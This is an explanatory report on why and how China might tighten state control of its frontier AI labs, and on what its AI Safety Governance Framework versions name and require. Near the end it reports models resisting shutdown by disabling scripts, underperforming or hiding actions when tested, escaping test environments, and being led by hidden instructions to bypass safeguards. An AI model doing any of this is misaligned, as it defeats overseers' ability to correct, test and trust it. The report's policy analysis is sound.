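# AI safety and social stability as motives for tighter Chinese state control of AI labs

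## What would tighter state control of Chinese AI labs mean?

Companies develop China's most capable AI models, and the government regulates these companies closely. It sets rules for what a chatbot may tell the public, keeps a list of the services that may operate, and in 2026 began requiring some leading AI engineers to ask permission before travelling abroad. But the companies still choose what to train and, within the rules, what to release. Tighter state control would move some or all of those choices to officials, who could take them over in many ways without buying or seizing a company.

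### The labs and who owns them

A frontier lab is a developer whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable available. China's frontier labs include two large private-sector internet companies, Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing) and ByteDance (the video app Douyin). They also include four younger firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026). He still held 81.6% of its Chinese operating company in August 2026, according to WireScreen (2026), which traces the ownership of Chinese companies. MiniMax and Z.ai have sold shares to the public in Hong Kong (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot has both private and state shareholders. China Daily reports that they include Alibaba and the internet group Tencent, and in May 2026 Yicai Global (2026) found the state-owned phone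 company China Mobile and the Beijing AI Industry Fund on the shareholder list. By August, WireScreen could trace 18.1% of Moonshot's Chinese company to government bodies.

The state is also investing in DeepSeek. The news portal 凤凰网, in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), relayed figures that The Information had obtained on the company's second funding round, in October 2026. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion), and state investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. In that first round, every investor except the national AI fund had to pay into an entity held by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, give up voting rights and lock the money in for five years unless the company went public sooner. The national fund kept its vote with an investment of 1 billion yuan, while Tencent invested 10 billion and got no vote. The fund's small vote does not outweigh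 Liang's four-fifths of the company, but these terms show that the amount an investor puts in is not a reliable measure of its control.

### The agencies

The Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, sets policy direction and leaves others to handle particular models. Its 2025 study session on AI development and safety was its first meeting devoted to the subject since 2018, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

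The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) holds most of the day-to-day power. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC began as a manager of online content. It took on cybersecurity, data and algorithms during the crackdown on technology companies of 2020 to 2022, according to a history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sits under the CAC. It writes the technical standards that turn broad legal duties into requirements a company can check its product against. It also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and remedies first published in 2024.

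The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has a different job, mainly to get Chinese industry to build and adopt new technology. It was one of the seven agencies that signed China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which produces text, images or video. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, did not sign them. Its natural interest in the labs is in stopping foreign governments from stealing their secrets and recruiting their staff. It does that work largely out of public view, so its influence is hard to judge from published rules.

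### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Sheehan and Singer point out that this blurs the line between the extreme risks that "AI safety" usually refers to abroad and many other issues, from hacking to the policing of politically sensitive content.

The official slogan *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), which The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* translates as "coordinating development and security", supports two readings in Chinese. An engineer could take it to mean that China should build powerful models and test them well enough to prevent accidents, while a censor could take it to mean that the industry may grow as long as nothing it makes threatens the party.

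*Anquan* can also refer to keeping know-how in China. Rules in force since 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may harm China's "industrial *anquan*" or "technological *anquan*", as 黃 (2026) reports in *怕都跑去美國？*. In 2023 the legal scholar Zhang Linghan used the word to argue for lighter regulation, in an article whose title the Carnegie Endowment translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". A promise of more *anquan* for AI is therefore weak evidence of which danger its drafters had in mind, and may not mean that they wanted stricter rules.

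### Seven levels of control

The Cairo Review argues that seizing a company is "only the outer edge of a broader continuum", and that the questions which matter sooner are who holds a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. Arranged roughly from the lightest to the heaviest, the levels are these:

1. Published rules, which tell companies in advance what they must and must not do. China has had them for generative AI since 2023, in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services.
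2. Approval before release. A company must get a new chatbot onto an official list, through a procedure called registration, before it offers the service to the Chinese public.
3. State access to models, meaning that officials can examine or use a model on demand, even one that its developer has not released. China has not reached this level. The Cairo Review places mandatory government access among the steps that Beijing might take later, in a crisis.
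4. State authority over release, meaning that officials decide case by case whether a finished model goes out. China has reached this in part, for release abroad. In October 2026 DeepSeek and MiniMax won state approval for global use of their models, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026).
5. Control of staff, capital and computing power. China has reached this for staff and capital. Some top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek need permission to go abroad, and Beijing made the American company Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. Over computing power the state has influence, but it does not ration the labs' supply.
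6. Merger of the labs, or of their main decisions, under one authority. China has not done this.
7. Ownership. None of the six labs belongs to the state, though state funds hold minority stakes in some.

Access to a lab's models would go further than chatbot registration, which covers products that a company has finished and wants to sell, because it would include models that may never go on sale. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had started to build a standard set of safety tests to deal with problems such as data leaks and false answers. These tests give officials a better way to assess models but do not entitle them to examine unreleased ones. The United States has taken a step toward such access with an executive order of June 2026, which the Cairo Review describes as setting up a voluntary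 channel for labs to give the government access to models for 30 days before release.

The state's authority over the release of AI models is now changing. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Six days later, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, published the news about DeepSeek and MiniMax. AsiaOne, which carried the Reuters story, wrote of "state approval", but the business outlet 第一财经, relaying the account's post in *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), wrote that the two firms had completed registration formalities. The difference matters because officials who approve releases can also refuse them, while officials who register releases may only be recording them. The catalogue was still out for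 public comment, and it was not yet clear which role officials would have. They have at least considered going further, meeting leading firms in the summer to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

The travel curbs show how far the state can intervene in a private company without changing its ownership. Bloomberg, as relayed by 黃, reports that such curbs used to apply mostly to executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some top academics. In 2026 they spread to private technology firms, and by September to the spouses and children of some executives, who now need permission even for short trips. The state has also restricted capital. After forcing Meta out of Manus, Beijing moved to limit American investment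 in companies with sensitive technology, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. With computing power, the state has mostly offered help. One scholar told China Daily that state-backed investors increasingly provide access to computing power and data along with money. A lab that depends on this help has a reason to stay on good terms with its supplier.

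Beijing does not have to impose these levels of control in order. It already controls some engineers' holidays, but it still has no general right to inspect what they are building.

### Steering, centralisation and nationalisation

Tighter state control could take three main forms. State steering means that the state directs private firms through rules, finance, computing power, government purchasing and informal instruction, without owning them. Centralisation means that one state authority makes the decisions about training, accessing and releasing frontier models, with or without state ownership. Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership of a lab.

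Nationalisation and centralisation can each happen without the other, though people often treat the first as the extreme form of the second. If one commission in Beijing had to approve every large training run and every release at DeepSeek, control would be centralised even if Liang kept his 81.6% stake. Decisions about frontier models would stay as scattered as before if six provincial governments each nationalised one of the six labs and made them compete.

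For now, Beijing's control of AI labs is best described as steering. The Cairo Review makes this case, arguing that Beijing already has so many ways to influence private firms that it would gain little from seizing one, and would risk driving away the engineers who make it valuable. These powers are also divided among several bodies. The CAC handles content, the commerce ministry handles exports, and state funds and state-owned companies invest separately. A lab can be under heavy pressure from all of them without any single office deciding what it trains.

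### Three fears and a rival explanation

Beijing has three possible motives for wanting more than steering. The first is concern about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI will contribute to harm on a very large scale. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or people might lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system, which specialists call loss of control. The second is control of information. A chatbot answers millions of private questions, and no censor can read each answer before it goes out. The third is social stability and regime security. Social stability is the absence of unrest and mass grievance, and AI could threaten it by destroying jobs, for example. Regime security, which officials call "political security", is the protection of party rule.

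Sheehan and Singer see all of these motives behind the 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. They say the party fears AI's effects on work and education, losing its grip on the information environment, and AI escaping human "and therefore the party's" control. The last fear combines the motives, because a system that nobody can shut down is a hazard to everyone and, for the party, also a power inside China that it does not control.

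The main rival explanation for tighter control is competition with the United States. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and both governments treat AI as a source of national strength. Even if China's leaders did not fear accidents, chatbots or unrest, they would still have reason to keep their best engineers at home, keep their best models out of American hands and steer scarce chips to the strongest labs. Tighter control is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they have those fears. Bloomberg's sources described the travel curbs as a way to stop technology and expertise from flowing to the United States.

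### Telling the motives apart

Official explanations alone cannot show why China would tighten control of its AI labs. When the October export proposal raised worries that China was closing up, Yuyuan Tantian replied that the catalogue was at its core about drawing boundaries and did not simply restrict exports. That may be true, but a government would want to calm foreign customers and its own companies whether it feared the misuse of its models or wanted to keep technology from a rival, and it would publish much the same reassurance in either case.

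The design of a rule is better evidence of motive, because companies have to comply with its details, including what it makes labs test for. Officials worried about biological weapons would have labs check whether a model gives useful help with dangerous pathogens. Officials worried about information would have them check its answers on forbidden political topics. Officials worried about rivalry might care only about who receives the model, not how it behaves. Sheehan and Singer judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. Weapons and loss of control appear in the framework, which is not binding.

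The conditions that trigger a rule can also indicate what its drafters were worried about. A University of Cologne blog describes Chinese rules for AI services that users may come to rely on too heavily. Providers must carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they pass 1,000,000 registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. User thresholds make sense if the worry is addiction or an effect on public opinion, since both grow with the audience, but a model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous even with ten users. A threshold based on training compute or the model's capabilities would suggest that the drafters had catastrophic risk in mind.

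The October proposal covers the transfer of AI technology abroad and its deployment on foreign servers. It does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), according to ChinaTechNews in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). This exemption fits rivalry as a motive well, since the technology stays in China. It fits fear of misuse less well, because someone abroad can also ask for dangerous help through a website. A safety motive is still possible, though, because a company can monitor the users of its own service and cut them off, but it cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

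The agency in charge of enforcement also gives evidence of motive. Enforcement by the CAC suggests a concern with information, and enforcement by the commerce ministry suggests a concern with trade and foreign rivals. The order in which agencies sign a rule can help too. The Carnegie Endowment notes that rank on a major regulation is one measure of bureaucratic influence in China, and that the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, right after the CAC. That suggests the government was trying to protect growth while it policed content. But agencies can take on work beyond their original purpose. The CAC also guided the framework that discusses weapons and loss of control, so its name on a future rule would not prove that the rule was about censorship.

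## Does China's leadership worry about catastrophic AI risk?

Since the summer of 2024, China's leaders have described the dangers of AI in increasingly specific terms, and in 2026 Xi Jinping said that people must always keep AI under their control. These statements are good evidence that AI safety has become an official concern. It is harder to tell whether the leaders worry about catastrophe, because most of the official response deals with leaked data, false information and forbidden content.

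### The Third Plenum Decision

The party's Central Committee made its most authoritative statement on AI safety in July 2024, at its Third Plenum. A plenum is a full meeting of the committee, and the party uses the third one in each five-year cycle to set economic and social policy. The resulting Decision contains some 300 reform measures and, according to Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, mentions AI four times. Two of the mentions concern support for the AI industry and international cooperation on AI. The other two, in separate chapters, concern controlling it.

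In paragraph 51, in the chapter on national security, the party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. A more literal translation of the Chinese (建立人工智能安全监管制度) would be "establish an AI safety supervision system". The paragraph is about public safety. It starts with emergencies and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety and biosecurity, and ends with a single sentence on cybersecurity and AI.

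Generative AI comes up in paragraph 40, in the chapter on culture. The party promises to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence", right after a plan to manage media and online public opinion together.

The separation helps with the ambiguity of *anquan*. If paragraph 51 were only about censorship, it would repeat paragraph 40 in an odd place, next to disasters and unsafe food. The official translation also uses "safety", where some earlier documents used "security", as the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI points out in *AI Safety in China* (2025), its review of the previous year. But neither the placement nor the translation shows which AI accidents the party was worried about.

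Officials have since explained the phrase in different ways. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the official explainer to the Decision mentions jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu province, writing in the party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Bit Wise, called the phrase "the clearest indication we've seen" that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. That seems right, but the explainer's list suggests that pathogens and runaway systems were not the leaders' main concerns.

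The Decision binds officials, not companies, because it is not a law. Under paragraphs 57 and 60, party committees at every level must carry out the Central Committee's decisions, name a department for each reform, set tasks and timelines, and submit to inspection of the major reforms. The plenum's communiqué sets a 2029 deadline for all the reforms, according to China Daily's *CPC Central Committee adopts resolution on further deepening reform comprehensively* (2024). Officials therefore have to be able to show an AI oversight system by then.

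The party did not say which agency would be responsible or what would count as a system, so a set of voluntary standards might qualify. TC260 moved first, publishing its AI Safety Governance Framework within two months. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy, described the framework as a roadmap "or even a wishlist".

### Warnings and emergency plans

In August 2024, Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, told the state news agency Xinhua that China would develop standards for safety testing and emergency response, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The dangers he named were leaks of personal information, fabricated information and violations of intellectual property, which are all ordinary problems for an internet regulator. He also promised to strengthen China's own large models and computing power and to guide their use across the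 economy.

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. Concordia AI reports that he called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable event with a large impact, and compared safety measures to the brakes on a car. He also said the world should learn from the UN's record in governing nuclear security and biosafety. Nuclear weapons and pathogens can kill huge numbers of people, so Ding's comparisons came much closer to catastrophic risk than Zhuang's examples. But he was speaking to a foreign audience, and a warning against disorderly competition also suits a government whose main rival is restricting its supply of chips.

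Xi's remarks at the Politburo study session of April 2025 are harder to explain as diplomacy, since he was addressing his own colleagues. He told them AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the Chinese government had not used about AI before, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. He also called for systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. The newsletter describes this as one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document.

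However, the wording is less distinctive than it looks. The party had already promised monitoring and early warning for biosafety, disease and national security in general in the Third Plenum Decision. Xi may simply have been adding AI to the list of hazards for which the Chinese state keeps emergency plans. That would still be a real change in AI's status, but he could have made it without having any particular disaster in mind.

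In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines that put this into practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that under the guidelines companies should set up response teams, run drills, monitor their models, suspend a service when necessary and report significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and attacks on AI systems. The highest of their four severity levels includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. The drafters classified a model explaining hacking techniques as a harmful content incident, and they left out loss of control. A company that followed the guidelines would probably be quicker to shut down any dangerous model, but the drafters mostly described the kinds of incidents that the CAC already handled.

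### Xi's four questions

In January 2026, at his first formal meeting of the year with ministers, Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and urged a whole-of-nation effort to remove the bottlenecks in Chinese technology (TechRadar, *Xi Jinping says epoch making technological transformation of AI can change the human race*, 2026). In July he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending in person (Vaid, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, 2026).

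There he asked four "questions of the times" (时代之问). The first, in the newsletter Sinocism's close translation of the speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), is "when machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?" Xi also asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the divide keeps widening. Sinocism translates *anquan* as "safety", while Xinhua's official English text has "security".

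Xi answered the first two questions in general terms. He wanted laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same passage he objected to countries that overstretch the idea of national security in AI, most likely a complaint about American export controls. Earlier in the speech he had encouraged open source. If misuse were his main worry, he would probably have been more careful about encouraging it, because developers cannot recall model weights once they are released. In November Xi repeated the call for human control at talks in Shenzhen with Donald Trump, who warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

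### What has become law

Some of this language entered a statute in October 2025, when China revised its Cybersecurity Law and added Article 20. Under the article, the state will support AI research, help to provide data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. It is in the chapter on "support and promotion", which lists what the government intends to do. Concordia AI concludes that the article creates no new obligations for developers.

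The party's Proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, its blueprint for economic policy from 2026 to 2030, is similar in this respect. The party asks officials to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications" (translated by Geopolitechs in *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*), and then to strengthen AI governance by improving laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines. Xi gave the Politburo nearly the same list in April 2025. The passage on governance does not mention any particular danger.

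China still has no national AI law. In May 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, said one was "under preparation", but two months later an official of the legislature signalled that lawmakers would move in small steps and rely on existing rules where they could, according to Concordia AI. The revision of the Cybersecurity Law fitted that approach. The government has since become more ambitious. On 3 November 2026, officials at a National Development and Reform Commission briefing said that China would speed up work on basic, comprehensive AI legislation, the business magazine Caixin (2026) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*.

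Scholars have already written model laws that the government could draw on. A group under Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the third version of its draft in March 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the draft would require licences for high-risk applications of AI and protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers or deliberately distorted safety assessments. It would also have the government adjust or abolish rules that hinder innovation or compromise safety. The licences matter most for state control, but they would cover uses of AI and would not by themselves let officials decide what a lab may train.

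Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who said in 2023 that failure to develop was the greatest threat to security, led work on a competing draft. In 2025 Zhang and Zhou wrote an article in the journal *Science* with employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Concordia AI, they approved of the way Chinese rules exempt research and open-source releases, but accepted that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks" and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. They also urged Chinese developers to give better evidence that their most advanced systems are safe. So the people most likely to influence an AI law are considering catastrophic risk, and staff from at least two labs were willing to express that concern publicly. The officials who write the actual bill may not agree.

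### The scientists and diplomats who carry the concern

A small group of senior figures, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has done much to bring catastrophic risk into official discussion. One of them, Andrew Yao, is the only computer scientist in China to have won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, and Xi has written him a public letter of praise. In 2024 Yao told the World AI Conference that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

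Xue Lan, an expert on technology policy, advises the State Council. He also chaired the science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep it always under human control. Premier Li Qiang described human control as a red line at Davos in January 2024, and Xi used almost the same words as the norms in Shanghai in 2026. Advisers like Xue had introduced the phrase into official use years earlier, though it is simple enough that Xi's speechwriters could have come up with it on their own.

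Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, gives the group diplomatic weight. In February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit, she helped present the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. In a launch document, its members called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

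CnAISDA had few resources to set such thresholds. Singer and colleagues found in mid-2025 that it did not test models itself and appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. The British institute, by contrast, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues think its leading members are truly worried about catastrophic risk, but the government probably backed them mainly to get a seat in international discussions.

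The group's influence therefore depends on persuading officials who do have power. Some of its arguments are easy for Beijing to accept. Fu, for example, has defended open-source models against the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns that releasing powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. She concedes that they may be easier to misuse but argues that their openness helps people find problems. That position lets China take part in the safety debate without asking its labs to stop releasing open-source models, which have won them users around the world.

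### Sincere concern or diplomacy?

The best evidence of sincere concern is what officials and state-backed researchers write for a domestic audience. In April 2025 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in the party's theory journal *Qiushi* that AI and other new technologies could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and how societies are governed, and he called for stronger risk assessment to keep them controllable. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in another party journal that existential risk from AI belongs on the national security agenda. He proposed an institution to coordinate safety work between the government, industry and researchers. Researchers at a think tank under the science ministry warned that AI could help people design bioweapons and recommended that China register the institutions and staff who work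 on dual-use technology. AI Safety in China, which describes all three pieces, notes that Chinese regulators had otherwise shown little interest in the link between AI and biology.

These authors had no need to impress foreign diplomats, and the last two proposals would bring researchers under closer supervision. But Chen is the only one of them with power over policy, and his essay can be read in other ways. He also accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking those trying to catch up, and he heads a ministry responsible for political security as well as counter-espionage. When he says that a technology must be controllable, he may be thinking of spies and dissidents as much as of rogue AI.

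China has made one firm commitment about a catastrophic risk. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should keep control over nuclear weapons. This is more than routine diplomatic language, because a nuclear accident could kill millions of people, but the commitment applies to armed forces and places no requirements on the labs.

Those who see this concern as mainly diplomacy can point out that China's leaders have talked most about human control of AI at Davos, the UN, an international conference in Shanghai and a summit with Trump. They can also point out that on 6 November 2026, three days after officials promised to speed up an AI law, the legislature ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (People's Daily, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Xi had presented the organisation in July as an answer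 to the call of the Global South, and much of what he offered alongside it was training and technology for developing countries. Vaid describes his speech as a vision of AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance.

The lack of a binding law is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chinese officials have until 2029 to carry out the Decision and governments often legislate slowly even on matters that worry them. The officials' choice to begin with fake information, privacy and data breaches, when they had a broad mandate on AI safety, is more telling. The most reasonable conclusion is that China's leaders regard AI as a hazard that the state must be ready to contain, and that some of them have heard and partly accepted the arguments about catastrophe. There is much less evidence that they would slow their labs down for that reason. Singer and colleagues also judged that growth came first,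 but they thought a major AI incident could quickly change that.

### Do the leaders expect AGI?

Part of the disagreement is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Xi's talk of thinking machines would sound like a practical warning if he expected AGI within a few years, but otherwise it might be little more than rhetoric.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that the party has been pursuing AGI for years. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI already included research on general AI. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute devoted to AGI, and in 2025 Shanghai launched a programme that divided AGI into fields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan, with milestones for 2027,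 2030 and 2035. Johnson takes the plan's emphasis on AI agents and foundation models to mean that AGI had become a national goal. He thinks Beijing's leaders see widespread use and frontier research as supporting each other, so he rejects the common view that they care only about applications.

Johnson shows that parts of the Chinese state fund work under the name of AGI, but the evidence about the top leadership is thinner. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech on AI, and Johnson's claim about the "AI+" plan rests on his own interpretation of its goals. The Chinese term he translates as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI", which already exists. A city that announces a programme under this name may just be investing in large language models.

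The Politburo's 2025 session on AI also offers little evidence that Xi expects the technology to match the human mind soon. According to AI Safety in China, the official summary mentioned neither AGI nor generative AI, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models in public. Xi asked for an "application-driven orientation", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. Even when he called AI epoch-making in January 2026, he compared it with quantum computing, biotechnology and the early internet, as a leader might with any very important technology.

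Beijing could worry about some catastrophes without believing in AGI. A model does not need to match people at everything to help someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Fear of losing control of AI, however, grows with expectations of how capable and independent it will become.

Rather than making Xi more cautious, a belief in AGI could persuade him that China has to reach it first, and he might then tighten control of the labs to speed them up. Johnson expects something like this, predicting more prescriptive targets for computing power and model capability, along with rules to keep frontier work "safe, reliable, and controllable". He takes that phrase to mean in line with the party's internal security and military priorities.

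## Which dangers do China's official AI safety frameworks name, and what do they require?

The Third Plenum told officials to set up an AI oversight system but left them to decide what it should contain. Their fullest answer so far is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2024 and has rewritten every September since. The framework covers censorship failures, lost jobs, bioweapons and AI that escapes human control, and it has become more specific about the extreme dangers. But it is only advice, and it gives officials no power to stop a lab from training or releasing a model. Companies are supposed to manage the dangers themselves.

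### Who writes the frameworks

TC260 has released each version during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, most recently version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 developed version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance with companies and research institutes, including the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, which is one of the CAC's technical centres. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0, so at least one frontier lab helped to write advice meant for it.

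The framework now sorts risks by their origin. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, such as a model's tendency to make things up. Application risks come from how people use it. Derivative risks are the technology's wider effects on society, which in version 3.0 include AI escaping human control. The framework proposes technical remedies for each group and adds management measures for governments and companies.

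Xi has used the same vocabulary. In his Shanghai speech of July 2026 he distinguished "inherent and secondary risks", where "secondary" translates the same Chinese word as "derivative". DigiChina's *Forum*, from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, treats this as a possible sign that he worries about safety flaws in the design of models. Two months later TC260 presented version 3.0 as a search for the right answers to Xi's four questions. Any Chinese committee would cite Xi's latest speech, so the citation is weak evidence of his interest. His use of a standards committee's categories is more interesting, because it suggests that people who know the technical documents help to write his speeches.

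### Political content and jobs

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content could threaten. It also describes "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to spread fake news, disturb social order and steer public debate with automated social media accounts. Its remedies are to detect false or unexpected output, deal with it under existing law and develop better ways to spot AI-generated material. Sheehan and Singer found the same "unwavering focus" on information content in version 2.0.

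This concern also runs through the technical passages of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Attackers can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards by hiding instructions in the text it reads. The framework says the model may then produce "illegal information" (违法信息), a term that in China covers banned political speech as well as material such as instructions for fraud. A lab that makes its safeguards harder to bypass will therefore use much the same engineering to block questions about forbidden history and questions about nerve gas, so technical advice of this kind is a poor guide to which danger it was written to address.

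The framework has become clearer about jobs. The 2024 version said only that AI was changing "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" and might disturb the social order. The 2025 version, Sheehan and Singer report, predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". Version 3.0 lists AI's impact on the structure of society among the derivative risks.

The frameworks' remedies for this danger were very weak at first. A table at the end of version 1.0 matches every risk with countermeasures and lists two for disruption of the social order. Developers should screen training data and outputs for discrimination, and AI systems in government, infrastructure and other key sectors should have emergency controls. Neither measure would prevent job losses. A standards committee has few tools against unemployment, so the gap reflects TC260's limited powers more than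 any lack of party concern about mass layoffs.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and open weights

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It told developers to keep sensitive data from these fields out of their training sets and to get better at tracing what customers use their systems for. Version 2.0 added that extremists might get such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

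The advice on training data is a rare case where the framework tells labs to leave something out of a model because of a catastrophic risk. However, it does little about retrieval, because a model can search for a document it never saw in training. Version 1.0 also tells developers to test their models regularly, but it does not describe a test for dangerous help with weapons or a result that should stop a release.

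Cyberattack has risen furthest up the list of dangers. In 2024 it was one of several "cyberspace risks", alongside leaks of office secrets. Version 3.0 gives it its own category, and the preface lists it first among the new dangers. In that category, TC260 describes three problems. People with no technical skill can now launch a complex attack by describing it in ordinary language. Defences that look for known patterns may fail against attacks that adapt. An AI system with a legitimate task may also attack another system on its own because that helps it finish the task. TC260 adds that, in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly carried out multi-step simulated attacks on their own and have broken out of the test environment.

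Open-weight models are the most awkward subject for TC260 because China's labs release so many of them. Version 1.0 recommended open-source release to strengthen the AI supply chain. The main risk it identified was that flaws in a base model would spread to the products other companies built on it. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. Version 2.0 warned that such models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", but the only remedy it proposed was to assess more carefully how flaws spread.

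Version 3.0 states the problem more exactly. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy. The same paragraph criticises closed models, whose rules are opaque and whose safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit. The law scholar Wen Yuheng writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 also calls for stronger safety management of the open-source ecosystem. A government that feared misuse above all would have good reason to want a say before a model's weights are released, but version 3.0 treats misuse as one drawback to weigh against those of closed models.

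### Models that resist control

Version 1.0 covers loss of control in one sentence, at the very end of its list of risks. It says AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, "become self-aware" and try to seize power from humans. The remedy listed in the table is emergency controls for AI in key sectors, the same as for social disruption.

The drafters took the subject more seriously in version 2.0. According to Sheehan and Singer, a new appendix on trustworthy AI began with human control, and the drafters asked for a system that lets people make the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations" they suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" to shut the system down at once. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

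By September 2026, TC260 was describing AI as already speeding up its own development, with models that learn, optimise themselves and improve recursively. Its preface to version 3.0 says people need to watch carefully whether the technology's pace and direction will outrun human foresight and control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control, and its main example is agents that behave uncontrollably. The framework's instructions for keeping AI under human control repeat, almost word for word, what Xi had said in Shanghai.

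A separate box uses industry reports to describe "unintended autonomous behaviour". Some models ordered to shut down kept working after changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to score higher.

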